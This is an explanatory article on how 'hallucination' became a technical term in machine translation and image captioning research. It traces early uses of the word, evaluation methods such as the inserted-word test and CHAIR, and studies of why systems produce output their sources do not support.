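# How "hallucination" became a technical term in machine translation, image captioning and summarization

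## Generating text from a source, and the earlier meanings of "hallucination"

In research on text generation, a hallucination is content in a system's output that the source does not support. The source may be a sentence to translate, a photograph to caption or a news article to summarize. Most people encountered the term after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in everyday use it now means almost any false statement by a chatbot. The older technical sense is narrower. It concerns faithfulness, which means saying only what the source supports, rather than factuality, which means being true of the world. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but unfaithful.

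### How a system generates text from a source

The neural systems for which researchers worked out this sense, mostly between 2018 and 2020, had two main parts. An encoder reads the source and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each word of a sentence or region of an image. A decoder then produces the output one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the source and the words so far. If x is the source and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the output words, the probability of the whole output is a product:

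P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Attention links the encoder and the decoder. Before each new word, the decoder computes a score for every encoder vector, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. When the next English word should translate a German verb, a well-trained system puts most of the weight on that verb's vector.

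Each training example pairs a source with a reference, which is a human-written output for that source. At each position, the training procedure supplies the source and the preceding reference words, then adjusts the system's parameters to make the next reference word more likely. Karpathy's blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gives a small example without a source, in which a network with a four-letter vocabulary learns the string "hello". Given "h", the network scores "h" at 1.0, "e" at 2.2, "l" at −3.0 and "o" at 4.1. The correct next letter is "e", so training raises its score and lowers the other three, repeating the process until the predictions match the string.

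When the model is used, it has no reference text to follow, so a search procedure has to pick the output. Beam search, one such procedure, keeps several candidates at each step. Suppose "The" has probability 0.6 as the first word and "A" has 0.4, and the most likely second word is "dog" in both cases, with probability 0.4 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Picking the most likely word at each step gives "The dog", with probability 0.24. A beam of two keeps both first words and gives "A dog", with probability 0.36.

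No step in this process checks whether the source supports a word. Much of any sentence is predictable from the words before it, and the probabilities a model assigns to the next word from those words alone are its language prior. A decoder can make many reference words more likely by learning this prior well and using the source only weakly. It must also output a word even when no part of the source is relevant, because the attention weights and the word probabilities each still add up to 1. A wrong word then becomes part of the context for the next one, and the prior makes a fluent continuation of the mistake likely. The problem is worse when the references contain information missing from the source.

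Karpathy's networks generated text from a prior alone, without a source. One, trained on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia, produced meaningless sentences with headings, lists and correctly closed brackets. Another, trained on essays by the investor Paul Graham, endlessly repeated one phrase about startups when Karpathy set its sampling to favor the most likely character almost every time. Translation researchers later found both well-formed but meaningless text and endless repetition in systems that did have a source.

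The standard scores were poorly suited to catching any of this. BLEU in translation, ROUGE in summarization and CIDEr in captioning are overlap metrics, which compare the words and short word sequences of an output with those of the references and don't use the source. Take the reference "The company raised prices in March after a strike." An output that wrongly ends in "after a flood" shares eight of its nine words and seven of its eight word pairs with the reference. "Following a walkout, the firm charged customers more in March" is faithful, but it shares only four of its ten words and one of its nine pairs. Averaging also hides errors, since a few outputs unrelated to their sources barely change a score over thousands of sentences. Researchers still used these metrics to measure hallucination. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti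 and colleagues, 2024) examined 103 papers and found that 87 tried to measure hallucination, about 35% of them with statistical scores, a group that includes BLEU and ROUGE.

### From misread news to invented web addresses

Programs whose expectations override their input existed before neural text generation, and the fault was already called "hallucination". In the late 1970s FRUMP, a program from Yale, summarized news stories by fitting them to stored expectations about common kinds of event. Tait's 1982 conference paper, *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, explains how such programs work and where they can go wrong. They hold a bundle of predictions for each topic and must select the bundle that suits a text.

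Tait's example is a text in which a man takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays and goes home. "Tuna" activates every bundle connected with food: eating in a restaurant, shopping in a supermarket, cooking in a kitchen. Tait's own program, Scrabble, drops a bundle once its failed predictions outnumber its successful ones. It drops the restaurant bundle after the first sentence. The kitchen bundle predicts the first sentence but not the second, so its successes and failures are equal, and Scrabble drops it after the third. A program that settled on the kitchen bundle would wrongly report that someone cooked a meal.

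The conference paper has no special word for that error, but Tait's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, does. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, quotes the passage where Tait calls the problem "the hallucination of matches" because FRUMP had managed "to see in the incoming text a text which fits its expectations", whatever the text said. Tait was most troubled that a system could misread a text completely and give no sign of difficulty. He would not call such a system robust, and he thought no analysis at all would probably be better. He presents Scrabble as much less likely to produce misleading summaries than some earlier systems. Tait's use of "hallucination" is very close to the later definition, in which a system's expectations lead it to produce unsupported output that is fluent enough to pass as correct.

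In image processing, "hallucination" meant something researchers wanted. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to remove noise from fingerprints, such as the gaps that sweat pores leave in the ridges. (Histories of the term date this thesis to either 1985 or 1986; he submitted it to the California Institute of Technology on September 2, 1985, and the degree is from 1986.) He planned first to build a network that turned random input into clean, plausible fingerprint patterns, and then to modify it so that a real, noisy print produced a clean pattern close to that print. He used "hallucination" for the first stage, in which the network relies on learned fingerprint patterns and has no real print as input. He got the second stage working for one-dimensional slices of prints, but not satisfactorily for whole images.

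Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, combined the two ingredients in a single formula. Their aim was to enlarge tiny faces from surveillance video, from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, so that 192 measured values had to yield 12,288. Many large images would shrink to the same small one. Their method therefore looks for the large image G that minimizes

−ln P(small image | G) − ln P(G)

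The first term penalizes a G that would not shrink to the recorded image, and the second penalizes a G unlike the faces in the training set. The second term determines any details that the recorded pixels leave open, and the extra pixels are "in effect, hallucinated", a phrase that Baker and Kanade had already used in a technical report of September 1999. With about 5,000 training samples, the method beat ordinary interpolation on nearly every test face. It did worse than interpolation on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly of outdoor scenes, as expected of a method that pushes everything toward a face.

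The word next turned up in translation, as the name of a variable. Statistical translation systems, the generation before neural ones, learned from sentences paired with human translations, and they first had to work out which words matched which. Deng and Byrne (2005), in *HMM Word and Phrase Alignment for Statistical Machine Translation*, treat the target sentence as a series of phrases v₁, v₂ and so on, and attach to each phrase vₖ a binary "hallucination" variable hₖ. If hₖ = 1, a real source word generates the phrase. If hₖ = 0, an imaginary empty word, NULL, generates it. (The values run opposite to what the name suggests.)

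The Chinese *tā dǎkāi mén*, word for word "he open door", translates as "He opened the door." "He", "opened" and "door" get h = 1 and link to the first, second and third source words, while "the" gets h = 0 because Chinese has no articles. The model gives every phrase the same fixed probability p₀ of being an insertion. For "the", it then uses the probability of that word given NULL, t(the | NULL). The model's position in the source stays at the second word, so it links "door" as if "door" came directly after "opened".

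This does not describe a translation failure, although some later histories list it as an early description of one. A human translator produced the sentence pair, "the" is correct, and h = 0 in the equations means only that the word has no counterpart. "The" would not count as a hallucination under the later definitions either, because it adds no content unsupported by the source.

Karpathy's post brought the word to neural language models. One of the Wikipedia samples linked to a Yahoo address that did not exist, and he wrote that "the model just hallucinated it". The network had no source to be unfaithful to, so the error was one of factuality. This use is therefore a precursor of the chatbot sense more than of the source-based one. Further down, he captioned a page of invented mathematics "More hallucinated algebraic geometry", where the word covers the entire output, much as it does in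 Baker and Kanade.

### The dispute over who used the word first

Ben Zimmer, who writes on language for *The Wall Street Journal*, traced the AI sense to Karpathy's post and wrote that researchers working with Google picked it up in a 2018 conference paper, Lee and colleagues' study of neural translation. He dates the first use at least 33 years too late, since Tait used the word in 1982 and the noun had already appeared in a 1971 paper on the machine reading of handwriting. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also begin their account too late, with Baker and Kanade.

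Zimmer could still be right about the neural branch, but the passage Pearson quotes from him gives two dates in sequence and doesn't mention the paper citing the post. The term also spread by at least one other route. In the LessWrong post *LLMs and hallucination like white on rice*, the writer recalls meeting it on Language Log, a linguistics blog, in connection with an April 2017 entry about odd output from Google Translate.

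Pearson's alternative is that computer scientists "coined and recoined" the word in two separate lineages. It meant a misreading in text processing, but a method and all its output in image processing. The limited evidence from citations fits this account. Baker and Kanade's conference paper has 16 references, none of them to Mjolsness, who had used the word for a similar idea 15 years earlier. Deng and Byrne credit their hallucination process to earlier work by Och and Ney on NULL alignments. Karpathy gives no source for the verb. He opens his post with his own work on image captioning, so he may well have taken it from computer vision, but this is a guess.

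No known chain of citations runs from Tait to the neural papers. More likely, researchers coined the term more than once, though this is hard to prove because an ordinary English word can pass between researchers in conversation without appearing in a reference list. Pearson's lineages are best treated as two families of meaning, without assuming that each user learned the word from the one before. They do count against a suspicion, which Pearson finds in the writer Naomi Klein and other critics, that the industry chose the term because it flatters the product, since Tait used it as a complaint.

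### The objection to the metaphor

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu make the most common objection to the term in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). They argue that hallucination "implies perception", a false sense impression that can lead to false beliefs, and that a language model has no sense impressions and no beliefs in the usual sense. They add that in medicine the word indicates a malfunction, whereas a chatbot that gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion is working as designed. In *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta report a further objection from the psychiatrists Østergaard and colleagues, who argue that the metaphor stigmatizes people with schizophrenia by associating their symptom with a machine's faults.

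Critics agree less on a replacement. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a person produces without meaning to deceive. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for "bullshit", speech that is indifferent to truth, and they apply it to a chatbot's true statements too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mills and Angell's proposal, "AI mirage", which implies that the user, not the machine, experiences the illusion. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit".

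Defenders of the word mostly argue that hallucinated text resembles a psychological hallucination. Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) starts from a psychological definition, a perception that a waking person has without an appropriate external stimulus, and notes that it feels real. Hallucinated text likewise seems to be based on the source and is hard to spot at first glance. This answers only part of the objection, because the person deceived is now the reader, a point that is explicit in the term "mirage".

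The word's history also offers a partial answer to the objection that "hallucination" treats the machine as a person. According to Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023), "hallucinate" meant to be mistaken or misled when it entered English in the 1500s, and the perceptual sense of "hallucination" was first recorded in 1646. The answer is only partial because modern readers think of the later sense. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports Gunkel and Coghlan's argument that "bullshit" also treats the machine as a person.

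The objection applies most strongly to chatbots that answer without a source document. When there is a source, anyone can compare the output with it and identify what the source doesn't contain, so the definition needs no claim about what happens inside the system.

Vagueness has been the more practical problem. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined 103 papers and found that only 44 defined the term. They also counted 31 different ways of framing it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) still finds no consensus. It cites a study of researchers in which 40.46% preferred "fabrication", but keeps "hallucination" as the general term.

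## Translations that lose contact with the source sentence

Translation researchers use "hallucination" for an extreme failure in which the output has little or nothing to do with the source sentence, so most mistranslations don't qualify. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, show the range of errors by comparing translations of the headline "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" from English-to-Spanish systems they trained on growing shares of the same data.

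With 1/1024 of the data, about 400,000 words, the Spanish output was a hallucination meaning "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". With 1/64 of the data, the output meant "Syrian strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". This is an ordinary mistranslation, because only "Syrian" has no support in the source. The output at 1/512 is harder to classify. It meant roughly "List of a strategy to fight the election of leaves from Ohio", which keeps a strategy and an election but loses nearly everything else. Some later researchers call such partly related output "strongly detached" and wholly unrelated output "fully detached", according to *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025).

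### Fluent output in an unfamiliar domain

Koehn and Knowles also trained German-to-English systems, each on a single domain (law, medicine, software, the Koran or film subtitles), and tested each system on all five. Neural systems and the older statistical ones did about equally well in the domain they were trained on, but the neural systems usually did worse in the others. For example, the neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 BLEU on legal text, on a scale from 0 to 100, while the statistical one scored 10.2.

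One subtitle reads *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"). The neural system trained on software text translated it as "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The statistical system trained on medical text gave "Schaue by dich around", which is useless but obviously wrong to any reader. A reader who saw only the neural translations could miss the error, and Tait had made the same complaint about FRUMP's misreadings.

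Koehn and Knowles use the word once, without defining it, when they warn that "hallucinated content" will mislead people who rely on machine translation for the gist of a text. The blog post *Hallucination* credits Google researchers with naming the phenomenon in 2018. Koehn and Knowles had used the word in 2017, but the Google paper gave it a definition and a test.

### The inserted-word test

That paper is Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, which other researchers usually cite as Lee and colleagues. It applies the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Such outputs are rare on ordinary text, so the team provoked them by adding a single token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) to the source. Researchers now call the result hallucination under perturbation. The test has three steps:

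1. The system translates the original sentence. If the translation scores 0.09 or less against the reference, the researchers discard the sentence, because they are looking for good translations that a small change ruins.
2. They insert a token at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or at a random point in the middle. The candidates are the 100 most common tokens, the 100 least common, 100 from in between, and punctuation.
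3. The system translates the altered sentence. If the new translation scores below 0.01 against the old one, it counts as a hallucination.

The score is an adjusted BLEU that considers only single words and word pairs. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which reuses it, gives the weights as 0.8 and 0.2. (The blog post gives 1.0 and 0.8.) For two texts of equal length, the score is then

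p₁^0.8 × p₂^0.2

where p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the comparison text and p₂ is the same share for word pairs.

In an invented example, a system translates *Die Sitzung des Ausschusses beginnt um neun* as "The meeting of the committee starts at nine", while the reference has "begins" instead of "starts". Seven of the translation's eight words and five of its seven word pairs match the reference, so it scores (7/8)^0.8 × (5/7)^0.2, or about 0.84, and passes the first step. If adding *und* ("and") to the front of the German sentence changes the output to "Two players scored late goals before half time", the new output shares no words with the first translation and scores 0, so the test correctly counts it as a hallucination.

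If the output becomes "The roof of the old church was red", it is just as unrelated to the source, but "of", both instances of "the" and the pair "of the" match. The score is about 0.31, over 30 times the threshold, so the test misses the hallucination. The same sentence would also pass the first step as an acceptable translation. The opposite error is most likely with short sentences. "Many thanks" and "Thank you very much" both translate *Vielen Dank* but share no words, so a switch from one to the other would count as a hallucination.

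Agarwal and colleagues ran the test on German-to-English news translation. Their main system was a small version of Google's recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. According to the blog post, they could make it hallucinate on 73% of the test sentences when it picked the most likely word at each step, and on 48% with beam search. A small Transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence, hallucinated about 15% of the time. Because the test has more than 300 candidate tokens to insert, 73% is the share of sentences that at least one insertion can break, not the share of translations in which users would see hallucinations.

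Most of the remedies the team tried were general ways to stabilize a network, such as randomly switching off some units during training or penalizing large weights. One remedy, replacing the recurrent units with a type that cannot behave chaotically, made hallucination markedly more common. The best remedy was to add a perturbed copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set, but it worked mainly against the kinds of token and the positions that the copies covered. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* notes that, in practice, developers must know which hallucinations a model produces before they can choose the right additions.

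More basically, the first step discards any sentence on which the system hallucinates without being provoked. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) report that once researchers stopped provoking hallucinations artificially, existing detection methods worked less well than simply using the probability the system assigns to its output. They propose instead measuring what percentage of a translation comes from the source, reasoning that a hallucination draws little from it.

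### Memorized sentences and mismatched pairs

Agarwal and colleagues found that hallucination was visible in the attention weights and the decoder's stability, but they did not establish why one extra word had such an effect. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) offered an explanation based on the training data in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They also gave natural hallucinations, which occur without any perturbation, their usual names.

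A detached hallucination is fluent but completely inadequate. In an example from Raunak and colleagues, a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections is translated as a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination is inadequate and repeats words or phrases. In their example, a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas becomes a ramble about the United States that keeps repeating "has been". Agarwal and colleagues had also counted outputs that stayed in the source language or ended early, but Raunak and colleagues dropped both categories.

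Repetition alone is not always a reliable sign that a translation has lost contact with its source. *Rethinking Data Augmentation* reports a German translation of "To Select an Object" that means "To select an object in order to select an object", and calls it a hallucination. But the translation stays on the subject of the source, so it would not count as a hallucination under a definition that requires unrelated content.

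Raunak and colleagues suspected that memorized training examples were responsible for hallucination under perturbation. They trained ten systems on random subsets of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. The memorization value of a pair is the average quality of its translation by systems trained on the pair, minus the average for systems that were not. A high value means that a system translates the sentence well only if it trained on that pair. They took the 100 pairs with the highest values and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common words in front of every source sentence. At least one word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences and 1 of the random ones.

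The difference is large, but its size depends on the measure of quality. The figures above use a score based on overlapping characters. When the researchers counted only exact matches with the reference, the result was 8 against 4. The memorized sentences were also unusual. One is *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam*, which the reference translates as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Such sentences may be fragile partly because they are odd, and the study does not separate the effect of oddness from that of memorization.

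Raunak and colleagues attributed natural hallucinations to mismatched pairs, in which the English sentence does not translate the German one. Such pairs are common in data scraped from the web. The researchers added 21,000 of them, about 12% of the resulting training set, in four patterns. They then examined the translations of 21 German sentences by hand.

| Mismatched pairs added | BLEU on the ordinary test set | Translations of the 21 German sentences |
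|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 German sentences, each with a different English one | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| 21 English sentences, each with 1,000 different German ones | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence |
| The 21 German sentences, each with 1,000 different English ones | 34.03 | 16 oscillatory hallucinations |
| The 21 German sentences, each with one wrong English sentence, repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | The wrong English sentences, word for word |

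In the last two patterns, the systems had trained on wrong translations of the test sentences, so some failure was inevitable. The first two patterns are better evidence, because the 21 German sentences were new to those systems. But the sentences came from the same collection as the German halves of the mismatched pairs, so the systems had probably learned to produce unrelated translations for that kind of text. A sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation became a football player's comment on a victory. The ordinary BLEU scores hardly changed in any of the five cases. With only 21 sentences, the exact counts are uncertain, and from English to German they were lower, at 3, 2 and 10 instead of 7, 9 and 16.

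Distillation, a common way of producing training data, can multiply the problem because a new system learns from the translations of an existing one. Raunak and colleagues wrote a program that flags a translation if its meaning is very far from the source and it either repeats itself or also appears as the translation of another sentence. The program flagged 41 of the original training pairs. When a system trained on the original pairs, without added noise, translated the same source sentences, the program flagged 120 of its translations. It flagged 688 from the system trained on repeated English sentences.

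In back-translation, a system translates target-language text into the source language to create extra training pairs. Out of a million English sentences, the program flagged 7,280 German translations by a system trained on repeated German sentences, and 5,009 by one trained on mismatched pairs without repetition. A German-to-English system trained on the first set would be given the same German sentence paired with many different English ones, the pattern that had produced oscillation. This is a prediction, because Raunak and colleagues did not train such a system. Their program also missed many oscillatory outputs.

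### Training only on correct prefixes

Wang and Sennrich, in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift* (2020), look at the training method instead of the data. In training, the prefix (the words so far) is always correct, so a system is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. Early mistakes are more likely in an unfamiliar domain, and after one the system may rely less and less on the source.

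To test this, they trained systems in the normal way and then switched to minimum risk training. This method samples whole translations y from the system for a source x, scores each against the reference, and adjusts the system to reduce the expected loss:

Σ Q(y | x) × loss(y, reference)

Minimum risk training has a system learn from translations it samples itself, weighted by the probability it assigns to each and rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The samples include the system's own mistakes, which ordinary training does not cover. Wang and Sennrich trained one system on German medical texts and tested it on four other domains. They trained another to translate German legal texts into Romansh, a language of Switzerland with little training data, and tested it on blog posts. Minimum risk training reduced hallucination under domain shift, and they conclude that exposure bias is "partially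 to blame".

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provides evidence for the mechanism. Its experiment kept the source sentence unchanged and inserted a marker for an unknown word into the translation produced so far. This one marker was sometimes enough to cause a hallucination, and when it did, measurements showed that the system largely ignored the source.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Mismatched pairs teach a system to produce text unrelated to the source, while exposure bias explains why it fails to return to the source after a mistake. Both lead the system to rely more on its language prior than on the source. They suggest different remedies, and neither replaces the other. Minimum risk training still scores translations against the references, so if a reference is mismatched, it rewards the wrong output. Filtering the data would not teach a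 system to recover from its own errors. How much each cause contributes is still an open question, which an experiment could address by varying both in the same system.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation* adds training tasks that make the words generated so far a poor guide to the next word, such as producing the translation in reverse order, so that the system has to use the source. The source's measured influence on the output rose in all the translation tasks. Hallucinations outside the training domain became less frequent, and BLEU for English-to-German software text rose from 3.0 to 13.2.

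### Multilingual systems and large language models

All these experiments used fairly small systems for one language pair at a time. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied systems that cover 100 languages, the largest with 12 billion parameters, along with the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They altered English sentences by misspelling words, changing capitalization or inserting frequent words, and had the altered sentences translated into 31 languages. Average rates of hallucination under perturbation stayed below 0.3% at every level of training data. For the five languages with the most data, the rates were zero in all but one small distilled system.

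Natural hallucinations were a bigger problem, with rates well above 10% in some translation directions, mostly those with little training data and those from English. This is compatible with the perturbation result, because that test used only sentences that every system had translated acceptably. Some of the hallucinations contained toxic text that the researchers traced to the training data. Retranslating a failed sentence with a related system seldom helped, but a system with a different design and different training data often did better.

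ChatGPT failed in other ways, by translating into the wrong language, continuing to write after the translation was complete, or not translating at all. Domain shift also remained a problem for language models of that period. *Salute the Classic* (2024) trained one such model on text from single domains, much as Koehn and Knowles had done. Outside the training domain, the model translated better than conventional systems, but quality still dropped markedly and some hallucinations occurred.

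*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* revises the categories to fit such failures. "Instruction detachment" covers output in the wrong language and failure to translate, and "source detachment" covers added or omitted content. Many current models have hallucination rates near zero on older benchmarks. The paper argues that these benchmarks are too weak to expose the models' faults, and introduces a harder one. The new categories are much broader than the old definition because they include translations that contain nothing unsupported by the source, such as a correct French translation when the user asked for German, or a translation with a missing clause.

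Including added content captures errors that the old threshold excluded. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes AI-translated articles with swapped citations and new sentences that had no source. One translated draft about a French noble family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the page and found that it did not mention the family. A translation like this can follow its source almost everywhere, so the inserted-word test would pass it.

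## Captions that name objects absent from the image

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) defines object hallucination as the mention of an object that is not in the image. Computer vision researchers already used "hallucination" for the detail they deliberately invented when enlarging images of faces, but this paper used it for a fault. One unsupported word is enough, even if the rest of the caption is accurate, so the threshold is much lower than in translation, where an output has to be unrelated to its source.

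### How CHAIR counts objects

Their measure is called CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, and has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

A program counts the absent objects named in captions of photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection in which annotators outlined and labeled 80 types of object. It splits each caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to map the words to the 80 types, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as a unit so that it doesn't count the word "dog" as an animal.

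The program accepts an object as present if either the labels or the human captions for that image include it. The labels are too narrow to use alone. Annotators labeled dining tables, for instance, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables. Captions also leave objects out, because people rarely mention everything in a scene. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of the two sources made hallucination rates falsely high.

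"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" uses a photograph of a woman on a phone as its main example. The system Neural Baby Talk captioned it "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench in the photograph. CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, is 1/3 because the caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench. CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention an absent object, is 1 because this is the only caption counted. Another system, TopDown, wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores 0 on both measures. Yet the overlap metric CIDEr gives the caption with the bench a higher score, 0.87 compared with 0.54. The metric SPICE also scores that caption higher, while METEOR scores the correct caption slightly higher.

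### Better scores and more hallucinated objects

On the standard test images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the system. Systems with higher overlap scores generally hallucinated less. But when researchers trained a system to raise its CIDEr score, hallucination often increased.

In this method, called self-critical training, the system generates captions and learns to favor those with higher CIDEr scores. It raised TopDown's CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 (these scores are multiplied by 100, so the bench caption's 0.87 would be 87), but TopDown's CHAIRs also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. CHAIRs also rose for two other systems with attention. It fell from 15.4% to 14.4% for FC, a simple system that receives the image only once, before the first word, while FC's CIDEr rose from 95.8 to 103.9.

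Minimum risk training, which reduced hallucination in Wang and Sennrich's translation experiments, also has a system learn from its own scored outputs. The results may differ because overlap metrics penalize an unrelated translation heavily but, as Rohrbach and colleagues suspect of CIDEr, penalize a single wrong object only lightly. They also tested a system trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. It scored 79.3 on CIDEr, compared with 100.4 for the same system with ordinary training, but it hallucinated in 8.2% of captions instead of 10.7%.

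Rohrbach and colleagues removed components from TopDown one after another to find out which ones matter. The full system had a CHAIRs of 10.8% in this series. Replacing attention with a plain average over the image regions raised CHAIRs to 14.2%, and also removing the spatial features, which record what is where in the image, raised it to 25.7%. Most of the advantage of attention systems therefore seems to come from these features, and less from attention itself.

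Most systems hallucinated more often on unfamiliar combinations of objects. When the data was split so that no pair of objects in the test captions also appeared in the training captions, TopDown's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% and FC's from 15.4% to 21.3%. NBT's rate fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, but the comparison is unfair because its object detector had trained on images from the test set.

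"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" also tests whether CHAIR helps predict human ratings of captions. For 500 images, three workers rated each caption from five systems on a scale of 1 to 5. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.282 with the ratings. Adding 1 − CHAIRs or 1 − CHAIRi raised the correlation to about 0.32, and the correlations for METEOR and SPICE rose by similar amounts. The gains are consistent but small, and even the combined scores correlate only weakly with the ratings.

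### Evidence that language priors are responsible

Most of the hallucinated objects were plausible. The most common in nearly every system was a dining table, often following the word "sitting" or "top", as in "sitting on top of a table". Captions also often mentioned a sink that wasn't in the image after the word "kitchen". On average, the hallucinated object was the sixth word of a nine-word caption, so earlier words could have prompted it.

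A system might name an absent object because it misreads the image or because it follows its language prior. To distinguish these causes, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two additional models. The first uses only the image I and gives each object word w a probability, P(w | I), which is the word's image consistency. The second uses only the preceding words and ranks the candidates for the next one. If w has rank R(w), its language consistency is 1/R(w), so the top candidate scores 1 and the fifth scores 1/5.

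In one example, a system captioned a picture without a fork "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork." The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model ranked "fork" first. The error is therefore more consistent with the language model's predictions than with the image model's.

Versions of TopDown that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the language model, while those that hallucinated less made errors consistent with the image model. During training, FC's errors shifted from being consistent with the language model to being consistent with the image model, which suggests that a captioning system learns to write fluently before it learns to use the image.

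This evidence is correlational: hallucinated words are often ones that a language prior would make likely, but this does not show that the prior produced them. Removing the spatial features also gives a system less information about the image, and either that lack of information or a strong prior could lead it to mention a fork beside a plate when there is none.

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, tested the role of the image more directly by removing it. They had LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), caption an image. They then fed it the same caption without the image and compared its word probabilities at each step. Many of the probabilities hardly changed, but they illustrate this result with only a single image.

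*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses a much larger sample: descriptions of 5,000 MSCOCO images by Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Words for hallucinated objects depended significantly less on the image than words for real ones. Some difference is expected because the hallucinated objects aren't in the image. But a model that mistook a dog for a cat would still be relying on the image when it wrote "cat", so the result is evidence against misrecognition as the main cause.

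Sun and colleagues also asked LLaVA-1.5 whether the objects it had mentioned in 500 descriptions were in the images. It answered "No" in about 10% of cases, and object detectors tended not to find those objects either. In those cases, the model had apparently recognized what was in the image but still mentioned an object that wasn't there.

### What CHAIR misses

CHAIR checks only whether objects of 80 types are present. Suppose a system described the woman on the phone as "A man arguing on a red cell phone beside a fountain". The caption would score a perfect 0 on both versions of CHAIR, even if the color, the argument and the fountain were all invented, because "man" and "woman" both map to "person", the phone is in the image, and fountains are not among the 80 types. Sun and colleagues count such errors as hallucinations too, and group them into wrong attributes (including number and position)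 and unsupported inferences about actions, emotions or surroundings.

The program can also report hallucinations where there are none. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, report that the program often mistakes the color orange for the fruit, and they exclude the word from their main results. The program would also count an object as hallucinated if both the annotators and the caption writers had overlooked it.

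CHAIR's most serious weakness is that it rewards captions that say less. "A photo taken outdoors" names no objects, so CHAIR can't find an error in it. Researchers often report recall as well, which *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) defines as the share of the objects in the images that the captions mention. The caption above would have a recall of 0.

In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) extended CHAIR to NoCaps, a collection of images with many objects missing from MSCOCO, and grouped its 600 object classes into 139 categories. The systems they tested had been trained on millions of images with text, yet about 10% of their captions for MSCOCO images contained a hallucinated object. Training for CIDEr raised the rate of one system, VinVL Base, from 10.0% to 10.9% on MSCOCO and from 21.2% to 32.1% on NoCaps. The CIDEr-trained version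 described a garbage can with a face painted on it as "a picture of a dog". For another system, OFA Large, the same training lowered the rate on MSCOCO but raised it on NoCaps, so a test on MSCOCO alone would have missed the increase.

### Yes-or-no questions

Vision-language models made CHAIR harder to apply because they write longer descriptions, whose length depends on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues asked the original LLaVA to "Generate a short caption of the image", and 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they changed the prompt to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words and the rate rose to 62.7%. The change also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and another model on CHAIRi.

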